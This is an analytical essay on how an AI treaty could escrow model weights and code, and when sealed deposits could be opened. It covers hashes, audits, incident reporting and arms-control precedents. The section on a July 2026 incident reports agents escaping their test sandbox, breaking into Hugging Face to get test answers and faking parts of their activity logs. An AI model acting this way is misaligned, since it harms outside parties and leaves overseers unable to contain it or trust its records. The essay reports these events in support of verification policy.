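# When escrowed AI model material may be opened under a treaty, and who decides

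## What is deposited and what it means to open it

In escrow, one party leaves something valuable with a neutral third party, who releases it only on conditions agreed beforehand. Companies that depend on a supplier's software use escrow to get the source code if the supplier goes out of business. States that limit AI development by treaty could use it too. Each state would place its most capable AI models, or the means of unlocking them, in escrow, and the other parties could examine the models only on grounds listed in the treaty.

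The material is deposited under seal because of an old conflict in arms control. A state that wants to prove it is keeping an agreement has to reveal something, and what it reveals may make it weaker. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security trade-off and treats it as the central political problem for some agreements on AI. A sealed deposit postpones the disclosure, perhaps forever, but the parties then have to agree on what would justify breaking the seal.

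Suppose State A and State B have both joined such a treaty. A company in State A has trained a large model, and State A has placed a sealed copy with a depository, a neutral body that keeps such material for all the parties. The sealed copy is State A's deposit. Later, State B comes to believe that the model breaks the treaty's limits and asks for the deposit to be opened. State B is then the requesting state, and State A is the inspected state. A council of nine other states votes on the request, and a secretariat of permanent technical staff does the practical work.

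### Weights, code and keys

A current AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. They can also train it further for their own purposes, and in doing so remove the refusals its developer trained into it. The weights are therefore the part of a deposit that is most useful to a thief, and also the part that an inspector most needs to find out what the model can do.

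Training code contains the developer's method, including how it prepares the data, in what order the model learns, and how thousands of chips share the work. A state that obtained State A's training code without the weights could not immediately run State A's model, but it would know how to build one, and quite possibly how to build the successor. Inference code, which runs a finished model, reveals less, but it does describe the model's internal design, and the weights are awkward to use without it. A deposit meant for testing should also include the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and the ability to work through long tasks, because without it a model can look much weaker than it is.

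The last kind of material is the decryption key, a secret number that unlocks an encrypted file. A typical key is 256 bits long, short enough to write on a scrap of paper. The key is useless without the encrypted file, but anyone who has both can read the contents. If State A deposits the encrypted file and keeps the key, it can block any opening that needs the contents by refusing to hand over the key. If it deposits the key and keeps the file at home, the council can do nothing until State A admits inspectors. If the depository holds both, its own staff could read everything. Splitting the key among several holders is a compromise between these arrangements.

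### What encryption and a commitment can prove

Encryption turns a file into data that looks random to anyone without the key. Trying every 256-bit key would take up to 2^256 attempts, more than any computer could make. But encryption methods can become weaker as code-breaking improves. *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's newsletter, relays that three US agencies and a group of large technology firms are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography (methods designed to withstand quantum computers) after recent advances in code-breaking, though it adds that the situation is not yet clear. The ciphers used to encrypt large files are fairly safe from the quantum attacks known so far, but older public-key methods used to send the key, such as RSA, are vulnerable. A treaty meant to last for decades has to allow for this, because a spy who copies the encrypted deposit today can keep it until the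 encryption can be broken, and re-encrypting the deposit later would not protect that copy.

Encryption hides a file but does not stop its owner from swapping it for another. To prevent a swap, the treaty needs a commitment, a short published code that fixes a file's content without revealing it. The code comes from a hash function, a public procedure H that turns a file m of any length into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody can recover an unknown file from its string unless the file is predictable enough to guess. To rule out guessing, State A can mix in a secret random number r and publish c = H(r, m). When somebody later produces r and m, everyone can recompute c and compare. Finding any two files that share a 256-bit hash would take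 about 2^128 attempts, so if the codes match, the file is the one State A committed to.

If State A publishes only a hash of the encrypted file, the depository can confirm without decrypting anything that the sealed data have not changed. But it cannot tell whether the file contains a model, because encrypted noise looks exactly like an encrypted model. State A would also need to publish a hash of the readable file, and that hash can be checked only once somebody decrypts the file.

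Even then, the commitment does not prove that the state deposited the right model. State A could train a powerful model, deposit a weaker one, and publish the correct hash of the weaker one, and every later check would succeed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list ensuring that the correct model is tested among the main difficulties of testing another country's AI. They propose showing that the code and weights under evaluation are the same as those that ran during training or deployment. They would do this inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's secrets. They also warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

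Opening a deposit also cannot reveal material that was never deposited. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that the declared uses of large computing facilities comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, such as in hidden data centres. A deposit helps with declared models. If State B suspects a secret training run in an undeclared facility, opening the deposit may show that State A's official model complies with the rules but leave the suspicion unresolved.

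### Five degrees of opening

An opening is any use of the deposit that tells someone other than its owner something about its content. That covers a very wide range, and a treaty that spoke only of "opening" would force the council to choose between nothing and everything. Five degrees make the choice finer:

1. A check of the commitment. Staff recompute the hash of the deposit and compare it with the published code.
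2. A reading of records. Staff or inspectors read documents stored with the model, such as training logs, dates, the amount of computation and past test results, but not the weights.
3. A neutral test. Staff run an agreed test on the model and report only an agreed answer, for instance whether a score lies above a limit.
4. Supervised access. Inspectors work with the model or read its code themselves, in a controlled room and under watch.
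5. The handing over of a copy. Someone other than the owner receives the material in usable form.

A commitment check sounds trivial, and for a deposit that has merely sat in a vault it nearly is. It becomes more informative when there is a second file to compare. If inspectors find a model running in one of State A's data centres, a matching hash shows that it is the deposited one, with no need for anybody to see the weights. A mismatch is harder to read, because a harmless software update changes the hash just as thoroughly as a fraud does. (Hashing the deposit in pieces, as a hash tree does, would allow checks of single parts.)

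Records can settle many disputes about training limits, since a treaty may define its limit by the amount of computation used. But State A wrote the records, so they are credible only to the extent that outside evidence supports them. One way to check them is the "compute accounting" that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders re-run part of the declared work, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

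A neutral test requires somebody to decrypt the weights, and the security of the room then matters as much as the security of the cipher. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run computations without exposing the inputs. The output can be very small. Ten yes-or-no answers carry at most ten bits, while a two-terabyte file holds 16 trillion, so nobody could reconstruct the model from the answers. Even so, a single bit can matter a great deal if it reveals to State B that State A's model can design a weapon. The tests are a bigger problem. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of evaluating models to be at an early stage, and Baker and colleagues point out that even if a score is reliable, a limit on it may not address the danger that worried the parties.

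Supervised access partly avoids this problem, because inspectors can follow up an odd result with unplanned questions. But it also lets foreign inspectors learn State A's ideas. An inspector cannot memorise a trillion weights, but a trick that makes training much cheaper may be short enough to remember. Searching bags at the exit would not stop an inspector from leaving with it. Supervised access is therefore probably safer for weights than for training code, and a treaty could reasonably grant it for weights and withhold it for training code.

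Handing over a copy is different in kind because the access has no end. Each of the other openings limits what can be learned, and when it ends the staff can wipe the machines and lock the deposit again, though no one forgets what they have learned. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so State A cannot count how many copies exist. The recipient can show that it erased one disk, but not that it has no others. New keys at the depository protect only what is still there. If the council later finds that State B's accusation was false, a neutral test will have revealed one answer about State A's model, whereas a handover will have given away the model itself. Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgement about agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources between states. They find that such agreements are limited by whether the receiving state can credibly show that it will not use what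 it receives against the sender, and they expect that risk to stay decisive even after verification tools improve.

A treaty's rules should depend on what people receive rather than what the procedure is called. If the depository already has the encrypted file, giving its staff the whole key, with no control over how they use it, amounts to giving them a copy.

### What exists at the end of 2026

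No published proposal for an AI treaty appears to include an escrow of model weights with conditions for release. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking compliance between rival states, comes closest. Under one of its sample rules, developers should commit to every saved version of a model by giving a hash of it to at least one independent governing body, without revealing or depositing the model itself.

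The methods for verifying such a treaty are also unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the verification layers built into chips or attached to them until research makes substantial progress; whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner.

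Diplomacy is even less advanced. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, and udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

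Some proposals do without a depository. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a scheme in which confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form. Simple devices on the cables of State A's data centre record the traffic between machines and pass only signed hashes of it to State B. State A keeps the readable data. State B later picks some of the hashes at random, and State A must feed the matching data into an isolated computer on the site. That computer examines the data and outputs an answer in a format both states agreed in advance.

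Random picking can work well even at a low sampling rate. If State B examines one workload in a thousand and State A runs 5,000 forbidden ones, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99 per cent, provided that the isolated computer recognises forbidden workloads. State A also avoids having its most valuable file in a foreign vault, where every intelligence service would know to look for it. But State B loses any hold over the material if State A stops cooperating. State A can refuse the request or delete the data, leaving the refusal as State B's only evidence. Baker and colleagues observe that a treaty can define refusal as a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already assumes the worst when a state refuses. A deposit would let the council reach the contents after a refusal, but only if State A does not control the key.

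The scheme without a depository still needs rules on when inspectors may look further. Routine samples can be taken on a timetable, but one will eventually fail to match, and the draft acknowledges that the mismatch alone will not show whether the cause was cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a fault in the evaluation software. If State A can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, the checks will deter no one, but false alarms will wreck the agreement if State B treats each one as a breach. The draft therefore calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, that requires increasing disclosure until the failure can be attributed to error or malice. It leaves open how such a procedure might work. Whoever writes it will have to decide which events trigger it and who may halt it, as would the drafters of a release clause for State A's deposit.

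## Scheduled audits and incident reports as grounds for opening

A trigger is an event that a treaty accepts as a ground for considering whether to open a deposit. It is not evidence that the depositing state has broken the treaty, and it does not settle whether anyone will open the deposit. If the secretariat draws lots every January and State A's deposit comes up, that is a trigger, but nobody learns anything about State A from it. An accident caused by a model from State A may be a trigger even if the model complied with every rule. State A could also break the rules for years without a trigger occurring.

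A trigger should be something people can establish quickly without looking inside the deposit, such as the arrival of a scheduled date, selection by lot, or receipt of an incident report. If the treaty defined the trigger as "a breach of the training limit", State B would have to prove a breach before anyone could look at the material that might prove it.

Scheduled audits and incident reports both meet this standard, and neither requires one state to accuse another.

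### Audits by calendar and by lot

Every party is subject to routine openings, so being chosen for one carries no stigma. Arms control has long relied on routine inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, watching every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They also report that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility, which makes a visit unremarkable.

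A schedule or lottery also prevents rivals from choosing the target, so State B cannot pick the week before a summit to expose State A's newest model. But whoever runs a lottery could rig it. One safeguard uses the commitments described above. Each party picks a secret random number and publishes a commitment to it. After all the commitments are published, the parties reveal their numbers, and the last two digits of the total select one of 100 numbered deposits. As long as one party chose at random and kept its number secret, nobody else can control the result. A party that expects a result it dislikes could still refuse to reveal its number, so the treaty should penalise refusal, perhaps by automatically selecting that party's deposit.

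If the secretariat checks ten of the 100 deposits each year, in a fresh random draw, a false deposit has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection in any one year. Its chance of escaping for five years is about 59 per cent (0.9^5), and for ten years 35 per cent. To reduce the five-year figure to 5 per cent, the secretariat would have to check about 45 deposits a year. These figures assume that a check always exposes a false deposit. If it does so only half the time, the five-year figure with ten checks a year rises to 77 per cent.

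Those odds may be good enough to deter cheating, though they would be poor if the aim were to find every cheat. Naci Cankaya's working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such an adversary is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 41 per cent chance of detection over five years, the penalty would have to be about two and a half times what State A hoped to gain. Cheating on a larger scale is riskier, since three false deposits would all escape five draws only about 20 per cent of the time. But a cheater may need only one model, and there may be no penalty large enough to deter a state that expects to gain a decisive military lead.

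The draw can favour some deposits over others. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so checking a model after ten years is close to worthless. If the secretariat used eight of its ten yearly checks on the 20 most capable models, each would have a 40 per cent chance of selection every year, and a false deposit would have only an 8 per cent chance of escaping five annual draws. Old models would then go almost unchecked. The treaty would also need a published rule for ranking models, or whoever ranked them could use the ranking to target particular models for audit.

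Frequent checks increase the risk of a leak, because every check that decrypts the weights gives a spy or a careless technician another opportunity to expose them. If each check carried a 1-in-1,000 risk of leaking a model (an invented figure), ten checks a year would create a roughly 10 per cent chance of at least one leak within a decade. Repeated checks also disclose information gradually. State B learns little about State A from a single test score, but it can work out from yearly scores how fast State A is improving. Developers will also become familiar with the tests and may train for them.

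More frequent audits should open less of the material. The secretariat could recompute the hashes of all 100 encrypted deposits every month, since this requires no key. Staff could read the records once a year. Neutral tests need decrypted weights, so they fit better in the lottery. Supervised access would reveal a compliant state's methods only because an audit was due, and routinely handing over a copy would be even harder to justify.

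The cheapest check cannot catch a state that deposited a weaker model than the one it uses. To catch this, a routine audit has to link the deposit to a model in actual use.

### The Glass Perimeter

A 2026 proposal called the Glass Perimeter might supply that connection. It audits what leaves a data centre, using the kind of traffic recording described above. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also sets out this kind of recording. The proposal is named after the passive optical splitter at the boundary, which contains no electronics. The splitter copies every response that leaves State A's data centre to State B's hashing computer, and State A checks each hash before it goes out.

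For each output that State B picks for audit, State A feeds the original input, the model weights and a short description of the job into a sealed room. Computers belonging to each side then rerun the calculation and compare the hash of the result with the one recorded when the job first ran. State B's computer can also check the content for, say, instructions on making a weapon. Only a signed message leaves the room, indicating whether the inputs reproduced the output and whether the exchange complied with the treaty. This neutral test may be repeated thousands of times a day.

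At that volume random selection works much better than for 100 deposits. If a share p of all outputs breaks the rules, n random audits miss every one of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean audits, State B can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the traffic breaks the rules, and 10,000 clean audits lower that limit to 0.03 per cent, however large the data centre. Because the limit is a share of the traffic, a site that answers ten million requests a day could still hide up to 3,000 forbidden outputs a day, even though a single one would be too many for some dangers.

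The verifier decides which outputs to audit, by coin toss or on any other basis. Two rivals that inspect each other can probably accept this, since each can retaliate if the other uses audits to harass it. In a treaty with many parties, a joint lottery would be safer because no party could control which outputs are chosen. State B might also cause faults deliberately to learn something from how the system reacts. Each fault can leak one bit, so *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls for an agreed rate, above which faults would raise suspicion.

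Such an audit could show that the deposit contains a model State A really uses, at least in that data centre, which the deposit alone cannot show. The weights that reproduce State A's outputs would have to match the commitment to the deposited weights. The method suits finished models better than training, because training has no tidy pair of input and output, and rerunning a stretch of it might occupy the entire site. The treaty would also have to specify the response to a failed audit. A neutral third computer might judge the case, or human analysts might visit. Either way, the failed audit would itself be a trigger for considering a higher degree of opening.

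### What past treaties show about triggers

Researchers working with Uppsala University's arms control database have tried to measure how much triggers contribute to verification. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables: the number of verification mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, provisions for states' own surveillance, how much of a weapon's life cycle the checks cover, and whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or reject them.

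START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, scores highest, at 58.69. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scores 18.82. Treaties on high-risk weapons average about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed unarmed observation flights, scores 36.47, above the high-risk average, which the researchers attribute to its automatic triggers and depth of access. They conclude that verification in proportion to risk works best when it prioritizes automatic triggers and deep access. They think reporting duties and trigger-based checks would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to systems and training data.

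The score is too limited to support that conclusion. It covers what agreements provide for, and none of its six variables measures whether inspectors caught anyone cheating. The researchers also chose the weights, giving 2.0 to depth of access and 1.5 to automatic triggers, so treaties with automatic triggers rank higher partly because of that choice. The work was done in a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and is best read as a description of treaty design. Its findings are still a warning for a council of many states, because the top scores belong mostly to bilateral treaties and the researchers find weaker verification in multilateral ones even when the weapons are equally dangerous.

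Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a more practical reason for automatic triggers. States tend not to demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful patron, so an unexplained anomaly in computing should be able to trigger one without an accusation. Someone would still have to decide how large an anomaly must be to count, and State A will want a high threshold.

### What companies already have to report

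Unlike a scheduled audit, an incident report is filed because something has gone wrong, usually by the party whose material would be opened. Existing reporting rules for companies show what a treaty duty to report might look like.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets reporting deadlines that run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Under California's SB 53, time runs from the discovery of the incident, according to the text at Counsel Stack. Under New York's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, it runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according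 to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

| Rules | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |
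| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California and New York | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

The EU code requires a first report that gives the chain of events, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolution. The two American states ask for little more than the date, a short, plain statement, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

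The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) defines critical safety incidents very narrowly, listing four kinds. Three require harm: death or injury from tampering with weights or stealing them, death or injury from loss of control, or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under this definition, someone could steal a complete model without triggering a duty to report, provided nobody was hurt.

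Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident meets such conditions until somebody has investigated it, and that the purpose of a report is to produce that information. A treaty that copied the California definition would have the same fault, because it would require evidence at a stage when it needs only a reason to investigate.

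### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) reported that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype found a previously unknown flaw in the package server that was their only link to the outside. The agents used the flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

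Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. Its own security staff had noticed unusual activity, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company discovered it was behind the attack only when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. Earlier warning signs included unexpected communication among agents in May and an outage they caused in early July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs.

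It is still unclear who inside OpenAI knew what in May. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the groups agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated. Both reported review periods exclude May. Mission Local gives 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July.

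If a treaty had used California's definition, the attack would not have triggered an opening. An official of the state's emergency office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, as Arnold and Llerena had thought likely. The five-day rule in the EU code fits the event much better, and OpenAI's statement of 21 July may have come soon enough to satisfy it. An earlier trigger would have required a duty to report near misses, such as the misuse of the package server in May. The EU code mentions near misses only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident.

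The harm alone does not mean that OpenAI would have broken a treaty. The prototype may have stayed within any limit on training. A cap on offensive cyber capability would be more relevant, since the agents found and combined unknown flaws in two companies' systems. But only a test could show whether the models exceeded a particular cap. A rule on secure testing is the one OpenAI would most plausibly have broken, and that breach would not depend on how powerful the models were.

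After the attack OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it, in effect creating a sealed copy that only the company could open. If OpenAI had deposited a copy before the incident, a neutral body could have confirmed by hash that the model under investigation was the one that ran, and then tested it. Freshfields, a law firm, describes an EU rule that forbids providers of AI systems to alter a system before informing the authorities if the change might affect a later evaluation of the causes. A sealed copy held elsewhere would make such a rule much easier to enforce. But deposits would have to include internal prototypes like this one, which OpenAI never intended to release.

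The weights would also not have answered most of the open questions. Arnold and Llerena want to know how secure the test environment was, what prompts and incentives the agents had, which safeguards were missing and how long detection took. The answers are in logs and configuration files, so a treaty meant to help states learn from incidents should require them to deposit those as well. But logs can be unreliable too, since Mission Local, citing METR's findings, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity records. Hashing the logs as the system writes them would expose later changes but not entries that were false when written.

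### The Medicare portal

The other case concerns a delay in reporting. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. The gap of about three months does not by itself show whether the report was late. If OpenAI first found the access in September while going through old logs, a prompt report would have met every deadline in the table, but if its staff knew in June, the report would have missed them all. A deadline that starts at discovery is fair to a company that could not have known earlier, but it also rewards a company for not looking. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring companies to search their logs at fixed intervals.

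The case is even weaker evidence of a treaty breach than the attack on Hugging Face. Access to a portal does not show that a model exceeded a limit on training or capability, and unless the treaty had a rule on containing models, the access would be a matter for computer crime and privacy law. Testing the weights would therefore have been a poor first step. Sealed, dated logs would have been more useful, because the secretariat could have checked whether an alert existed in June and so whether anyone at the company had reason to know. A sealed copy of the June model would help only if the company had since changed the model and investigators needed to reproduce its earlier behaviour.

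### Whether an automatic trigger discourages reports

If every incident report led to an opening, companies would have a strong reason not to report. Suppose State A expects a loss L from an opening, and a concealed incident comes to light with probability q, in which case State A suffers both the opening and a penalty P. State A loses L if it reports the incident and q(L + P) on average if it conceals it, so reporting leads to the smaller loss only if P is greater than L(1 − q)/q. If one in four concealed incidents comes to light, the penalty has to exceed three times the loss from an opening, and for a leading model that penalty would be enormous.

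The comparison changes if an honest report leads to a milder opening than a concealed incident does. If the secretariat responds to a report by only checking the commitment and reading the logs, State A might lose just a tenth of L. At the same odds, it would then lose less by reporting than by staying silent, even with no penalty for concealment. The real figures are unknown, but it seems fairly safe to say that milder openings make reporting more attractive. States are also more likely to agree to this than to severe penalties.

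The objection has some support in practice. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting stays largely voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general announced an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. But The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company responded by asking for a stricter state law. That is weak evidence about willingness to report, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. Events inside a company, like those in May, have no outside victim to notice them, so q is much lower. Reports of these events are the ones that could give a treaty early warning.

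Current rules offer some protection to companies that report incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, as New York will from 2027. The European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports. That would suit near misses under a treaty, but not an incident serious enough to justify looking at a particular deposit.

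A workable rule would let an incident report automatically trigger only steps that put little burden on an honest state. The secretariat would preserve the deposited version, check that it matches its cryptographic commitment and read the relevant logs. Decrypting the weights would require a council decision and evidence beyond the report itself. If a state hid the incident, the concealment could justify considering a higher degree of opening.

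The treaty could also accept reports from victims, so that State A would not control whether the trigger occurs. California's law already lets members of the public file reports, and New York's will from January 2027. Hugging Face could have filed one on 16 July without knowing whose agents had broken in. But once a victim's government names the state responsible, the report becomes an accusation, and the treaty must also account for the accuser's motives.

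## Accusations and intelligence as grounds for opening

State B may suspect State A of a breach even when no audit is due and no incident has come to light. It can challenge State A openly, or pass intelligence to the secretariat and let the staff decide what to do with it. An engineer in State A might also report a breach without involving any other government. An open challenge carries some risk for State B, since the other parties will remember it if it proves baseless. State B risks very little by passing on intelligence privately, but the engineer may face prison for reporting.

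In each case, whoever has the suspicion must submit it to the council as a request. The request must be specific enough for the council to judge and for State A to answer.

### What a request should contain

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which states began signing in 1996, any party could ask for an on-site inspection to clarify whether someone had carried out a nuclear explosion. The treaty's detailed rules for these inspections are untried because it has never entered into force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a US commentary on the treaty's verification rules, summarises what an inspection request must contain, and most of those requirements would also suit a request to open a deposit.

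| A CTBT request gives | A request to open a deposit would give |
|---|---|
| The state to be inspected | The state and the deposit, identified by its published commitment |
| The approximate place and time of the explosion | The alleged act and when it took place |
| The boundaries of the area to be searched | The degree of opening sought |
| All the data behind the request | The facts behind the request and, as far as possible, where they came from |
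| The results of any consultation with the accused state | State A's explanation, if it has given one |

The CTBT bans only nuclear explosions, so a request need not specify which rule was allegedly broken. An AI treaty might limit training, cap certain capabilities and require secure testing, so a request should name the rule that State A has allegedly broken.

When an accusation states the rule and the facts, the council can see whether the requested opening could settle the question. For example, State B might write that State A exceeded the training limit between January and March while training the model in deposit 37. It might add that a data centre in State A drew three times the electricity its declared work needed, and that State A's explanation, a cooling-system test, would account for only a few days. State B might therefore ask the secretariat to read the training records. If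 it asked for supervised access to the weights instead, the council could fairly reply that the weights would be little help in establishing how much computation went into them.

Under the CTBT, the director-general checks only that a request is complete, helps the requesting state fill any gaps, and sends the request to the accused state within six hours. The treaty's technical staff have no power to state conclusions about compliance.

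A deposit treaty should probably also let its secretariat file requests, so that a tip or a whistleblower's report can lead to a request without exposing its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar power when it confronted North Korea in 1993.

### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had extracted a small quantity of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from the extraction. The two did not match. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, compared them to gloves from different pairs when he briefed the UN Security Council, in a statement published by the IAEA (1993). The mismatch suggested that there was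 plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. The analysis could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

The IAEA also had satellite images from a third party, the United States. Images taken during construction of a building at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre showed a lower storey that landscaping later hid. Two IAEA officials visited the building in September 1992 and saw one floor with some military equipment. Other images showed earth, trees and shrubs gradually covering a site laid out like a nuclear waste store that the agency knew in Iraq. Each kilogram of extracted plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so the waste is much harder to hide than the plutonium.

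Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When that failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), in the request he listed the discrepancies, identified the two sites and said that inspectors wanted to take samples there. The inspection agreement allowed a special inspection whenever the agency considered the information it had from North Korea inadequate for its task, so the request did not have to allege cheating.

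North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had raised the doubts, and that given those doubts it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. The agency's governing board saw the images in a closed session and, without a vote, called for access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the board found it in breach of its inspection agreement.

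The satellite images showed IAEA inspectors where to look, but the suspicion rested on samples they had taken with North Korea's permission, so the agency could answer the complaint about foreign intelligence. If the images had been its only evidence, it would have been asking its board to trust one of North Korea's enemies. North Korea still accused the agency's staff of acting for Washington, in a statement that the agency reproduced.

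The agency may have been lucky with the samples. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, recollections published by the American national laboratory PNNL, people involved in the case say that North Korea allowed the sampling because it did not know how much the laboratories could learn. They also recall that nobody had been using special inspections, because asking for one implied suspicion. The neutral legal wording had not removed that stigma, and it might not for deposits either.

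The request did not get inspectors into the two sites, but in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, Blix argued that it had still worked as an alarm. Inspectors seldom catch anyone in the act, he said, but a refusal is a sign that something may be wrong, and this one led to the matter going to the Security Council and to a deal with the United States in 1994. The agency never established how much plutonium North Korea had. The Pentagon and the CIA later concluded that it had one or two bombs, which Blix considered possible but a worst case.

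A deposit treaty could handle a refusal better if the depository held both the file and the key. State A might respond by announcing its withdrawal and demanding its deposit back. The IAEA insisted that its inspection agreement with North Korea remained in force until North Korea's withdrawal took effect, three months after notice. A deposit treaty should similarly keep the material sealed during the notice period and let the council finish handling any pending request.

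### Iraq, 2002–03

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States and Britain were accusing it of keeping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Blix now led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. The United Nations (2003) reported that by the end of February 2003 his teams had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, and that around a dozen countries had given them information.

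Blix later put the total at about 700 inspections, none of which found weapons of mass destruction. According to the IAEA Bulletin (2004), inspectors found something in only three cases at the sites suggested by intelligence agencies: a stash of nuclear documents, some rocket boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. That was very little given how certain the governments had sounded, though these figures don't give an exact success rate for the tips. Many of the 700 inspections had nothing to do with intelligence, and Blix told reporters only that his teams had visited "a great many sites" on such tips, as the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported.

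Two of the nuclear claims failed for different reasons. One was that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger, and several states had supplied documents as evidence. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* explains that IAEA staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that the documents were not authentic. The United States had handed over its copies only the month before. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) accepted the finding and noted that Washington had expressed doubts about the documents when it passed them on.

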